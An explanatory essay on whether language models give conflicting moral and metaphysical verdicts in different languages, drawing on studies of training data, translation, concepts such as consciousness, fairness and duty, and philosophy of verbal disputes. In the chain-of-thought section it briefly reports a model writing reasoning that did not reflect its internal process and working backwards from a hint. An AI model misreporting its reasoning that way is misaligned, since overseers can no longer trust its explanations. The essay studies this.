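# Do language models hold different moral and metaphysical views in different languages?

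## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most work in dozens of languages. A model can answer a moral question one way in English and the opposite way in Chinese, and the same can happen with metaphysical questions, such as whether an insect is conscious.

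*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the son has been with her for only six months. A model condemned the parents' ultimatum when it received the story in English, but took their side when it received a standard Chinese translation.

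In another of their stories, a woman's sister and brother-in-law have moved in with her after losing their apartment because of their child's medical debts, and she asks them to stop showering together. In English, the model judged her to be in the wrong because she had put a needless restriction on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it sided with her, writing that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the original story places the family in China.

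The model may have one morality for English speakers and another for Chinese speakers. These reversals would also appear if its verdicts on hard cases were close to random, or if the Chinese version of the story differed slightly from the English one.

### How one model comes to work in many languages

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. All languages share these numbers, but some influence them more than others.

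*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated each language's share of the training data by having models generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages that came out. English made up about 92 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1, 75 percent for Google's Gemma 3 and 73 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese supplied most of the rest. The method is indirect, but it ranked the languages in roughly the right order for Llama 2, whose maker published its figures. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the English share is only 43 percent. Models train on so much English partly because English web text is plentiful, varied and of good quality. According to *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), developers also often raise the English share to protect performance in English, where most applications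 are.

A model handles other languages partly by reusing what it has learned in English. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the answer then came out in the language of the question. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of a small European model while it translated the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. When they inserted that activity while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, the model could produce "moulin", the French for mill, so the inserted activity was not specific to any one language.

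Languages only partly share a common space of concepts inside a model. Körner and colleagues found that how well a language fits the space depends on how much training text it had. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second language to the training text shifted the positions of English concepts by more than they differed between English-only training runs. A mill is also much the same thing everywhere, so we can't assume that models share a concept like "duty" across languages equally well.

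In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant that refuses certain requests and handles contested topics in a certain tone. Developers' own ideas about good answers influence the model most directly at this stage. If the examples are mostly in English, the developer is relying on the trained behavior to carry over into languages such as Hindi or Arabic, and it may carry over only in part. Tests in English would not reveal this problem, and Li and colleagues point out that most safety evaluation is done in English.

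Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can change the answer, because the model continues from its own words, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it wrote out a calculation that they could find no trace of inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to that answer. So an explanation that appeals to family loyalty is good evidence of what the model writes in that language, but weaker evidence of what produced the verdict.

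A model that writes out its reasoning can also do so in a different language from the question. The input language is the language of the question or dilemma, and the reasoning language is the one the model reasons in. For example, a model can read a dilemma in Chinese and reason about it in English. Li and colleagues use such mixed conditions to find out which of the two languages affects the verdict.

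### What it means for a model to hold a view

Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything, but we don't need to settle that dispute here. According to interpretationism, one established position, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers more cautiously attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the systems people chat with. These terms let us describe the pattern in a system's behaviour without deciding whether there is a mind behind it.

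One can test whether there is a pattern at all. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief in each case, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

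That is decent evidence that strong models answer *as if* they held beliefs. But it comes from questions with a fact of the matter, and a model could answer consistently about kidney disease but not about paternity tests. Consistency on contested questions therefore has to be measured separately. A model's stance is the answer it tends to give, measured by how often it gives each answer when the question is repeated and reworded. A model that says yes 19 times out of 20 across different wordings has a clear stance, while one that says yes 11 times out of 20 has hardly any, and we learn little from its next answer. A model holds different views in two languages if its stances differ between them, which a single pair of answers cannot establish.

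### Moral theories and the surveys built on them

Research on this question often refers to two families of moral theory. In utilitarian reasoning, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone. In duty-based, or deontological, reasoning, duties and rights forbid some acts even when the outcome would be better. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander pushes one man into its path. A utilitarian would push him because one death is better than five. Someone who reasons from duty may refuse because the man has a right not to be used to stop the trolley.

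Few real answers rely on only one kind of moral reasoning. In the paternity case, a utilitarian would ask how the mother, child and grandparents will fare with and without the test, while someone reasoning from duty would ask what the parents owe a possible grandchild and whether demanding the test wrongs the girlfriend. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore score models' written explanations on ten ethical frameworks, including these two, and allow several to be present at once.

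Moral foundations theory is a psychological theory of what people care about morally, not what they ought to care about. It distinguishes several kinds of moral concern, or foundations: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) uses six questions to score each foundation from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores about 20 on care and on fairness but under 13 on purity. Liberals tend to score somewhat higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, while conservatives generally show the opposite pattern.

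In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues later used data from 25 populations to show that fairness covers two separate concerns, equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned). Their revised questionnaire measures six foundations. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society from which psychologists have drawn most of their subjects.

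Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have interviewed samples of the population in about a hundred countries about religion, family, work and politics, including how far acts such as divorce can be justified. The survey records people's answers in each country, and *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* proposes moral foundations theory as a way to explain why those answers vary.

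Researchers now give such questionnaires to language models and compare the scores with human ones. Farid and colleagues also gave their models the moral foundations questions, but they report the results only for completeness, because earlier work had found models' direct answers to psychological questionnaires unreliable.

### Four explanations of a difference

If a model answers a question one way in English and another way in a second language, the difference might be any of four things. The invented question "Does a rich man have a duty to help his poor brother?" can illustrate all four.

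An apparent difference between languages may be noise. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, all in English, and found a flip rate (the share of items on which the verdict changes) of 4 to 13 percent when the same question was repeated. Small irrelevant edits, such as a change in the weather, gave a flip rate of 7.5 percent, which is within that range. Retelling the same events from another point of view gave 24.3 percent. The verdicts were least stable on ambiguous dilemmas, which are the ones that make interesting test questions. In the invented case, the model says yes in English and no in the other language. If someone then asks fifty times in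 each language and the model says yes about six times in ten in both, the first two answers differed only by chance.

Poor translation, or the model's weak command of a language, could also explain a difference in answers. If the translator renders "poor" with a word that means "pitiable", the brother seems unhappy rather than penniless, and the model may answer that nobody has a duty to give him anything. Real translations contain subtler shifts. In one of the forum stories that Li and colleagues used, a sister-in-law "lives at home" with her mother, but in the Chinese version she "lies flat" there, a slang phrase for giving up on effort that already implies a judgment of her. The model can also introduce errors itself. Körner and colleagues found that their model turned the French "pécheur" (sinner) into a fisherman, which is "pêcheur" in French. Models also understand some languages better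 than others. Takase and Honda report that one version of Gemma 3 scored 96 percent on school mathematics problems in English and about 76 percent in Japanese. A model that misunderstands a mathematics problem in one language can also misunderstand a moral dilemma in it, though larger and newer models may well show smaller gaps between languages.

Conceptual variation is a difference in answers that arises because the key words of the two languages express different concepts. It can occur even when the translation is the best one available and the model understands it perfectly. Suppose the dictionary word for "duty" in the second language covers only what a court could enforce. Such a word is a near-equivalent, a usual translation whose range of use only partly overlaps with the original's. The model says in English that the rich man has a duty and says in the second language that he does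 not. These answers do not conflict, because the two questions have different meanings. Asked in the second language whether he would be acting badly if he refused, the model says that he certainly would.

The remaining case is value inconsistency, where the model gives incompatible answers to the same question in two languages. Here the translation is sound and the word for "duty" is used as it is in English. Across many repetitions and rewordings of the question, the model consistently says yes in English, but in the other language it consistently says that a man's money is his own and his brother has no moral claim on it.

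Even an accurate translation may not meet the condition "the same question in content". In the example of the couple in the shower, if the model treated the Chinese text as a sign that the family lived in China, it was judging two different households, and a single rule (respect local custom) could yield both verdicts. The model may have been wrong to guess where the family lived, but that is a mistake about the facts of the story.

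Several of these explanations can hold at once. Suppose the model answers yes to the question about the brothers 90 percent of the time in English and 40 percent in the other language. A better word for "poor" raises the 40 to 55, and a phrase for "duty" that covers moral as well as legal duties then raises it to 75. The remaining gap of 15 points could easily be chance if the question was asked twenty times in each language. If it was asked two thousand times, chance could not explain the gap, and it would start to look like value inconsistency. The effects won't always separate this neatly, since a model that has misread "poor" may answer no whatever word is used for "duty".

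## How words for consciousness, duty and fairness differ between languages

The example of the rich man and his poor brother used an invented language whose word for "duty" covers only what a court could enforce. Real languages have similar mismatches, and linguists, philosophers and psychologists studied them in people long before anyone asked language models such questions.

A language can lack a word for a concept that its speakers have. English borrowed "Schadenfreude" from German because it had no single word for taking pleasure in another person's bad luck, but English speakers surely knew the feeling before they had the word. People who share a concept can also hold different opinions. Two English speakers may mean the same thing by "fair" and still disagree about inheritance tax.

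When a language has no word for a concept, the translator has to use a near-equivalent, which can change the meaning of a question even if speakers of that language could understand the original once someone explained it.

### Consciousness

English speakers use "conscious" in several ways. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic is conscious again. Someone who notices a noise is conscious of it. Philosophers who ask whether a bee is conscious want to know whether it has any experience at all. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes's 1988 essay *—, yishi, duh, um in zavest* compares English with ancient Greek, Chinese and Croatian. The dash in the title stands for ancient Greek, which in her view has no word for either "mind" or "consciousness". "Yishi" is Chinese, "duh" and "um" are Croatian, and "zavest" is Slovene for "consciousness".

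The nearest Chinese word to "consciousness" is "yishi". Wilkes describes three modern uses of it, taken from the Chinese philosopher Qiu Renzong. As the opposite of matter, yishi includes everything mental, including emotion, will and personality. This is broader than "consciousness", since much of a personality is not conscious at any given moment. In psychology, yishi is the highest level of mental development, which requires language and is unique to humans. This is too narrow, because most English speakers would say that a baby in pain is conscious, and probably a dog too. Yishi can also mean being aware of or realizing something, which fits the person who notices a noise but not the question about the bee.

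Whether a bee has yishi depends on which sense of the Chinese word is meant. Psychologists use it for something that requires language, so in their sense a bee has none. In the sense that contrasts yishi with matter, a bee has some if it perceives a flower. Neither answer contradicts an English speaker who thinks bees might have experiences. Wilkes knew almost no Chinese or Croatian and relied on native speakers, so her account of yishi is a careful report of expert advice that is now several decades old. Chinese speakers today also use the word for what a person loses when they faint.

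The usual Japanese word for consciousness, "ishiki", is written with the same two characters and covers both being awake and being aware of something. "Jikaku" means people's awareness of their own condition or responsibilities, and "kokoro", which can mean heart or mind, includes feeling and will. A translator who chose "jikaku" for the bee would be asking whether it is self-aware, which is a much higher standard than having experiences.

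French uses one noun, "conscience", for both consciousness and moral conscience, which modern English separates. "Un chien a-t-il une conscience ?" can mean either "Does a dog experience anything?" or "Does a dog have a sense of right and wrong?", though the adjective "conscient" removes the ambiguity. The Portuguese noun "consciência" has the same two meanings. One Portuguese article translates it as "consciousness" in its English title, *Consciousness and Justice in Rousseau*, but as "conscience" in its English abstract.

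English separated the two meanings late. According to Wilkes, "conscious" in roughly its present sense first appears in a sermon of 1620, and in 1651 Thomas Hobbes still used it for two people who share knowledge of the same fact. "Consciousness" dates from 1678. When Pierre Coste translated John Locke into French, he had no ready word for "consciousness" and wrote "con-science", with a hyphen. Wilkes attributes the decisive change to René Descartes, who made consciousness the defining feature of the mental. The French philosopher Étienne Balibar, in *Identity and difference*, argues that Locke played a leading part in forming the modern concept.

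Aristotle wrote about sleep, dreams, pain, emotion and the five senses, but he had no word that grouped them as conscious. His "psyche", which translators usually render as "soul", belongs to everything alive, including plants. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn complained that Aristotle neglected the facts of consciousness. Wilkes replied that Hamlyn would have to give examples of what Aristotle left out, and she doubted that anything important was missing. Greek speakers obviously noticed their pains and dreams, but they may have lacked the concept of consciousness as a single feature that all these things share. Whether they do share one is still disputed.

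Wilkes warned that vocabulary alone proves nothing, since every language lacks words that others have, and no everyday language had a word for the electron before physicists needed one. She was suspicious of "consciousness" as a scientific term partly because people who consider consciousness central to psychology also tend to call it obvious, more like a tiger than an electron, and it would be odd for whole cultures to have no word for something so obvious. Languages also differ in which English terms are hard to translate. Croatian has a good match for "consciousness" in "svijest", but "mind" is difficult. Some of her advisers found "um" too intellectual, "duh" is rather too spiritual, and a medium-sized dictionary listed at least ten translations.

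### Fairness

In *English* (2006), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that "fair" has no equivalent in any other language. The word is also common, occurring 101 times per million words in a large collection of spoken British English, compared with 33 for "just".

Wierzbicka tries to keep English assumptions out of her definitions by using only a small stock of simple words, such as "good", "bad", "people", "do" and "because", which she believes every language has. She defines "that's not fair" roughly as follows. When people want to do things with other people, they know they can do some kinds of things but not others, because those would be bad for the people they are dealing with. Someone has now done one of the things people can't do. Anyone who knew about it would say the same, and other people can object, "you can't do things like this".

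"Just", by contrast, belongs to a society where some people rank above others and decide what happens to them. English speakers therefore call a king just but a teacher fair, and they call laws just or unjust but the rules of a game fair or unfair. Wierzbicka also denies that fairness means equal treatment. A father can be strict but fair with an only child, even though there are no siblings to treat equally. And it would be absurd to call a trader in a Moroccan market unfair for quoting different prices to different customers, because the buyers and the seller have never accepted common rules about prices.

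Other languages divide the meanings of "just" and "fair" differently from English. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is not "juste", they mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, as well as giving one person a bigger piece of cake than another. His English translator wrote "not fair", but an English-speaking child would be unlikely to say that breaking a plate is unfair. In Polish, "sprawiedliwy", the usual word for "just", can describe a teacher or a parent. Wierzbicka moved from Poland to Australia, where her daughters grew up with both languages. They used to protest "to nie fair", putting the English word into a Polish sentence.

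These examples support a claim about words, but Wierzbicka also writes that speakers of most other languages lack the concept of fairness, so it can hardly guide their behaviour. The economist Bart Wilson took up her argument in 2009, and the linguist Mark Liberman examined it in Language Log's *No word for fair?*. The main objection came from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. People in many countries give up money by refusing offers they think are too low, which is hard to explain if they have no notion of an unfair share.

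Wilson answered that people's sense of fairness varies a great deal across cultures, with average offers ranging from 26 to 48 percent of the money. But he also reported a range of 28 to 44 percent within the United States when experimenters changed how they ran the game. The American players had the word "fair" throughout, so it cannot explain that variation. Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that language explains the variation between countries either.

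Some of the objections are linguistic. Wierzbicka dates "fair play" from the end of the sixteenth century, but Liberman found it about a hundred years earlier in a poem by Robert Henryson, where a wolf asks whether it was fair play to frighten him so badly. Readers of the post disagreed about Swedish. One thought that "rättvis" matches "fair" exactly, while another pointed out that its noun means "justice", which makes John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" very hard to translate. An exact match may be too strict a test, because a word can have several meanings without its speakers confusing them. "Fair", for example, also means middling, as in "fair to poor".

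Dictionary equivalents of supposedly universal words such as "good" also differ in their range of use, so Wierzbicka has to pick out one shared sense and set the other uses aside. Someone could likewise look for a sense of "juste" that matches "fair". Her definition of "fair" is also hard to refute. A reader of Liberman's post objected that an offer of one dollar follows all the rules of the Ultimatum Game, yet people reject it as unfair. Wierzbicka could answer that, in her view, the rules of fairness need not be stated in advance, but then someone can always find an unstated rule to fit a complaint.

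If the definition succeeds, it counts against Wierzbicka's inference from a missing word to a missing concept. It uses only words that Polish has, so a Polish speaker could learn from it what "fair" means. Wierzbicka clearly understood the word when her daughters used it on her. She found it alien and, within a family, hurtful, and she could not have held that opinion about fairness without grasping the concept. But she had learned English by then, so her case does not show that people who speak only Polish already have the concept.

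### Duty

German "Pflicht" is a close match for "duty". Immanuel Kant used it for moral duty, and German speakers also use it for legal obligations, as in "Schulpflicht" (compulsory schooling). It does not cover import duties or a nurse being on duty, but those senses are easy to tell apart from the moral one.

Japanese "giri" is narrower, covering what people owe within particular relationships, such as returning a favour or giving a present to a superior. Some office workers give their colleagues "giri-choko" (obligation chocolate) on Valentine's Day. Japanese has another word, "gimu", for legal and civic duties. Neither is an obvious choice for a moral duty to help a stranger, so a translator might do better to ask whether one ought to help.

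Sanskrit "dharma" is much wider than "duty". It can mean the order of the world, religious law, right conduct, or the particular duties of a person's station and stage of life. A warrior's dharma is different from a priest's, so there may be no single answer to what "a person" must do. Some of these obligations would not look moral to most English speakers. Atari and colleagues describe research in which Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Their reason was a belief about pollution from the death, which an outsider who disagrees may simply not share.

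Confucian ethics ties obligations to relationships even more explicitly. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) explain in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* that "lun", part of a Chinese word for "ethical", chiefly meant relations between people in early texts. The tradition names five cardinal relationships: ruler and subject, father and son, husband and wife, elder and younger brother, and friend and friend. To apply this scheme to the rich man and his poor brother, we need to know which brother is older, which the English question leaves out. A son's duty to his father also differs in content from an official's duty to his ruler, and the word "duty" alone doesn't specify the content of either.

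Another central Confucian term, "li", covers ritual, etiquette, custom and morals. According to Dranseika and colleagues, early Chinese texts do not separate these meanings. English speakers usually distinguish rudeness from immorality.

### What people call immoral

Emma Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, in *Immorality East and West* (2015), tested whether this difference persists in modern usage. The standard Chinese translation of "immoral" is "bu daode". When the researchers asked 16 bilingual students to translate the English word, 15 wrote "bu daode". Another 31 had to choose between "bu daode" and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose "bu daode".

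About 600 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing gave examples of what a really immoral person does. Killing was among the ten most frequent answers in Canada and in Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Spitting in the street was a frequent answer among Chinese students, but Canadian and Australian students almost never mentioned it.

People may list whatever comes to mind first, so in a second study 480 students judged each of the same 26 acts as "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing 70 percent called spitting in the street immoral, against 11 percent of the Western students. Only 42 percent of the Beijing students called killing a person immoral, against 81 percent of the Western students. The other 58 percent in Beijing all said it was wrong but "immoral" wasn't the best word, perhaps because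 they saw killing as too extreme to be a matter of morals rather than law. If the only options had been "immoral" and "not immoral", most of the Beijing students would have seemed to find killing acceptable.

The third study, with 443 people in China and the United States, examined which qualities of an act go with the label. Participants sorted the acts again and rated how harmful and how uncivilized each one was. The researchers then calculated correlations across the 26 acts. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

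| Correlation with the share who call an act immoral | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful the act is | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| How uncivilized the act is | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80, but they differed over whether harm is what makes an act "immoral" or "bu daode".

This looks like a difference in concepts, but Buchtel and colleagues leave open the possibility that it is a difference of opinion. Both words may express the same idea, of something that deserves a special kind of condemnation, with Chinese speakers condemning different acts in that way. But as the researchers point out, this would suggest that people in China shun murderers less than people who spit, which would be strange.

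Students in Hong Kong also answered in Chinese about the word "bu daode", and their judgments fell between those of Beijing and the West. The paper attributes this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage. People in different places can therefore use the same word differently even when they share a written language, so the presence of "bu daode" in a question does not determine whose usage the answer should follow.

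Dranseika and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania. Some listed immoral acts and others listed "uncultured" ones ("bu wenming" in Chinese). The two Chinese lists shared seven of their ten most frequent acts, and the top three on each were being loud, littering and spitting. The two American lists shared only stealing. Among the Americans asked about immoral acts, 82 percent listed killing, but only one Chinese participant mentioned it. The researchers also tried "bu lunli", roughly "unethical", and "bu hefa", "illegal", and concluded that neither is an adequate translation of "immoral". If they are right, the mismatch exists because Chinese has no closer equivalent, not because a translator chose the wrong word.

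### Moral concerns across cultures

A questionnaire that covers many separate concerns depends less on any one word. In their largest study, Atari and colleagues gave their revised moral foundations questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 populations, each in a local language. The questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, a distinction that the English word "fair" can hide. Two English speakers may both call a pay scale unfair, one because the pay is unequal and the other because it isn't proportional to what people contribute.

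According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people in Western nations endorsed purity and loyalty least on average, while both mattered considerably more in countries such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. This could be purely a difference of opinion, since people who understand loyalty in the same way can value it differently.

Atari and colleagues also treated the six foundations as points in a network and measured how closely people's scores on one were related to their scores on another. For instance, people who care about purity might also tend to respect authority in one population but not in another. The most influential foundations in the network varied by population. This suggests that people in different populations connect the same concerns in different ways, which a comparison of average scores would not show.

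It is still weak evidence about language, because the comparison is between cultures. The 25 populations in the whole project used only seven languages, so many shared a language. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) also notes that the participants were educated enough to fill in surveys online. The questions may also work differently in different places. On the older questionnaire, Iranians and Americans responded in such different patterns that researchers could not compare their raw scores directly.

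### The same dilemma in a foreign language

People can also answer differently in two languages even when the concepts are the same. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Albert Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave people a dilemma in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. They randomly assigned participants to read it in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned later. In the first experiment, with 317 people and several pairs of languages, 20 percent said they would push the man when using their native language, compared with 33 percent when using the foreign one.

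One might suspect that Spanish, say, encourages people to think of the common good. The second experiment ruled this out by testing 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, some in each language. These are the shares who would push the man:

| | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

Willingness to push depended on whether the language was foreign to the reader. Switching from Spanish to English made the Spanish speakers more willing to push and the English speakers less willing. If the Spanish words expressed different concepts from the English ones, the switch should have moved both groups in the same direction.

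Poor comprehension does not explain the result well either. If people were guessing, their answers to a yes-or-no question should move towards 50 percent. But in a milder version, where pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track with one man on it, 81 percent chose to pull the switch in their native language and 80 percent in the foreign one. Some participants also took a short test of logical reasoning, and those working in a foreign language did slightly better. The effect was smaller in people who knew the foreign language well, at 20 percentage points compared with 32 for the others.

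Later research suggests that the effect is real but much smaller than these figures imply. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a meta-analysis of many studies that found the effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as the footbridge case. Even in those dilemmas, it was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

Its cause is also uncertain. Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone to his death. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), Janet Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian found the same shift in the footbridge case. But emotions were also weaker in the switch case, where judgments did not change, and the weaker emotions did not account for the shift. They suggest that social and moral rules come to mind less readily in a foreign language. On that account, people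 know in both languages that killing is wrong, but the rule influences their answer less in the foreign one.

A language may affect people's moral judgments even when it isn't foreign to them. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (2018) reports that among people who learned two languages early in life, answers to moral dilemmas depend on which language is dominant. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) reports a similar shift away from duty-based judgments in regional languages.

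## When answers in two languages conflict, and whether they should match

Whether a yes in English and a no in Polish contradict each other depends on what the two questions ask. If they ask the same thing, the model has affirmed and denied the same claim. If they ask different things, the model has affirmed one claim and denied another, and its answers conflict only if the first claim could not be true without the second also being true.

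Questions with the same content always meet that condition, and questions with different content sometimes do. For example, "brother" and "sibling" differ in meaning, but someone who says that Ewa has a brother and denies that she has a sibling contradicts himself. It is consistent to say that she has a sibling but no brother, since she may have a sister.

The same asymmetry applies to the rich man and his poor brother. A model could consistently answer yes in English and no in the language whose word for "duty" covers only legal duties. But it would contradict itself if it said in English that he had no duty at all and in the second language that he had a legal one.

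### A fair division in English and Polish

Suppose two friends, Ewa and Marek, agree to clear out a house for 1,000 euros and split the money equally. Marek turns out to be slow, and Ewa does four fifths of the work. They take 500 euros each. A model answers yes to the English question "Is this division fair?" The Polish version of the question uses "sprawiedliwy", the usual word for "just", and the model answers no.

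Both answers are true if the English question is about whether either friend broke the terms on which they were dealing with each other, and the Polish question is about whether each of them got what they had earned. The first reading is close to Wierzbicka's account of "fair". The second is tidier than real Polish usage. Nobody broke the agreement, and Ewa earned 800 euros but received 500. A bilingual person could give both answers in one conversation without changing her mind.

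If both words instead mean that the friends got what they earned, the model has said both that Ewa did and that she didn't, so one of its answers is false. Its answers are the same under either assumption, so we need further questions to find out which assumption is right. We could ask in each language whether anyone broke the agreement and whether Ewa's work was worth more than she was paid. If those answers match, the model has one view of the case, and the two words judge it by different standards. If it says in English that Ewa's work was worth no more than half the money, but denies this in Polish, its views conflict.

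People would judge most divisions the same way with either word, which is why dictionaries pair them. If Marek secretly kept 700 euros, for example, the division would be both unfair and not "sprawiedliwy". The choice of test cases therefore matters a great deal. A model would look consistent on ordinary divisions and inconsistent on cases where people agreed to something other than what they earned. Matching answers can also mislead. If the friends had worked equally hard, the model would have said yes in both languages, but for different reasons.

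### Banning the disputed word

The follow-up questions about Ewa and Marek are an informal version of a general method that Chalmers sets out in *Verbal Disputes*. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them, and people quarrel over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The people quarrelling all agree about how the man and the squirrel move.

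Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Speakers of two languages may have no shared expression to disagree about. In such cases, he suggests looking at what each speaker takes their own word to mean.

Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and asking the parties to state something they still disagree about. This remaining disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, so that settling it either way would settle the original too. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet will probably have nothing left to disagree about once they can't say "planet", except how astronomers should use the word. Two people who argue about whether free will is possible in a world where every event has a prior cause may still disagree about whether anyone in such a world deserves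 blame, which would show that their dispute was about more than a word.

When each side defines a word differently, Chalmers replaces it with two, one for each definition. For example, freedom-1 could be the ability to do what one wants, and freedom-2 the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If both sides agree on which kind of freedom moral responsibility requires and how much each kind is worth having, they have no substantive disagreement left. In the case of Ewa and Marek, fair-1 would mean keeping to the agreed terms and fair-2 matching pay to work. The division is fair-1 but not fair-2 in any language.

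Chalmers argues that once people agree on everything about fair-1 and fair-2, anyone who still asks which one is *really* fairness can only be asking how a community uses a word. He accepts that such questions are sometimes important. Courts have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and calling an act "torture" affects how people respond to it. If Ewa had a contract that promised her a "fair" share in English and a "sprawiedliwy" one in Polish, 300 euros of her share would depend on which version was binding.

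The study that let Beijing students call killing wrong without calling it "bu daode" already contained something like this test.

The method fails when the parties have no other words for their disagreement. A utilitarian and someone who reasons from duty might argue about whether it is right to push the man off the footbridge. If they can't use the word "right", they can still disagree about what the bystander ought to do. If they can't use "ought", "should" or any other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, though they may agree on every nonmoral fact about the case. Chalmers still considers their dispute substantive. In a language with only one moral term, banning that term would prevent people from stating any moral disagreement without resolving any. He calls a dispute "bedrock" when it is substantive but nobody can restate it in more basic terms.

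Chalmers thinks some disputes about consciousness are bedrock as well. Two people can agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it has experiences. Other philosophers reject one or both examples. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can detect, report and do, no question about its consciousness remains. Some ethical subjectivists hold that people who agree on all the nonmoral facts but seem to disagree morally are only reporting different preferences.

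### Moral Twin Earth

If moral words are bedrock, we still need to know when a word in another language is the same moral word. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment against one natural answer, that the two words must pick out the same acts or the same feature of acts. Their thought experiment is the main obstacle to excusing a model's moral reversals as differences in meaning.

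They adapted a story by Hilary Putnam about a distant planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers accept that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H₂O, so a Twin Earther who says "water is not H₂O" does not contradict us.

Horgan and Timmons argued against a theory on which moral words work in the same way. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) summarizes it, "right" might refer to whatever natural property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame. If people on Earth end up praising acts because those acts maximize happiness, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness. Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, whose people also use a word "right" when they deliberate, give advice and blame each other, but conformity to certain duties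 regulates their use of it. The theory implies that their word refers to a different property from ours. If a visitor from Earth said that pushing the man is right and a local said that it isn't, they would not be disagreeing, just as people on the two planets do not disagree about water.

Almost everyone who hears the story thinks they do disagree. *Moral Kombat* gives a version in which Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong and Kano, from another world, says they are not. If the theory were true, she would be asserting one claim and he would be denying a different one, so they would not contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the theory is false, and that moral words can share a meaning even when different properties regulate their use.

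R. M. Hare made a similar point about translation in 1952. He imagined a missionary who arrives among cannibals with a grammar book that translates one of their words as "good". The missionary finds that they apply the word to people who are bold and collect many scalps, while he applies "good" to the meek and gentle. Hare thought the grammar book was correct because both words are used to commend people, and the missionary and the cannibals disagree about whom to commend.

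A language model could end up in a similar position. Suppose writers in one language mostly praised acts that made people better off, writers in another mostly praised people for doing their duty, and a model learned both habits. Its two words for "right" would track different properties. On Hare's view, and on Horgan and Timmons's, a yes in one language and a no in the other would still be conflicting answers to the same question, provided that people use both words to decide what to do.

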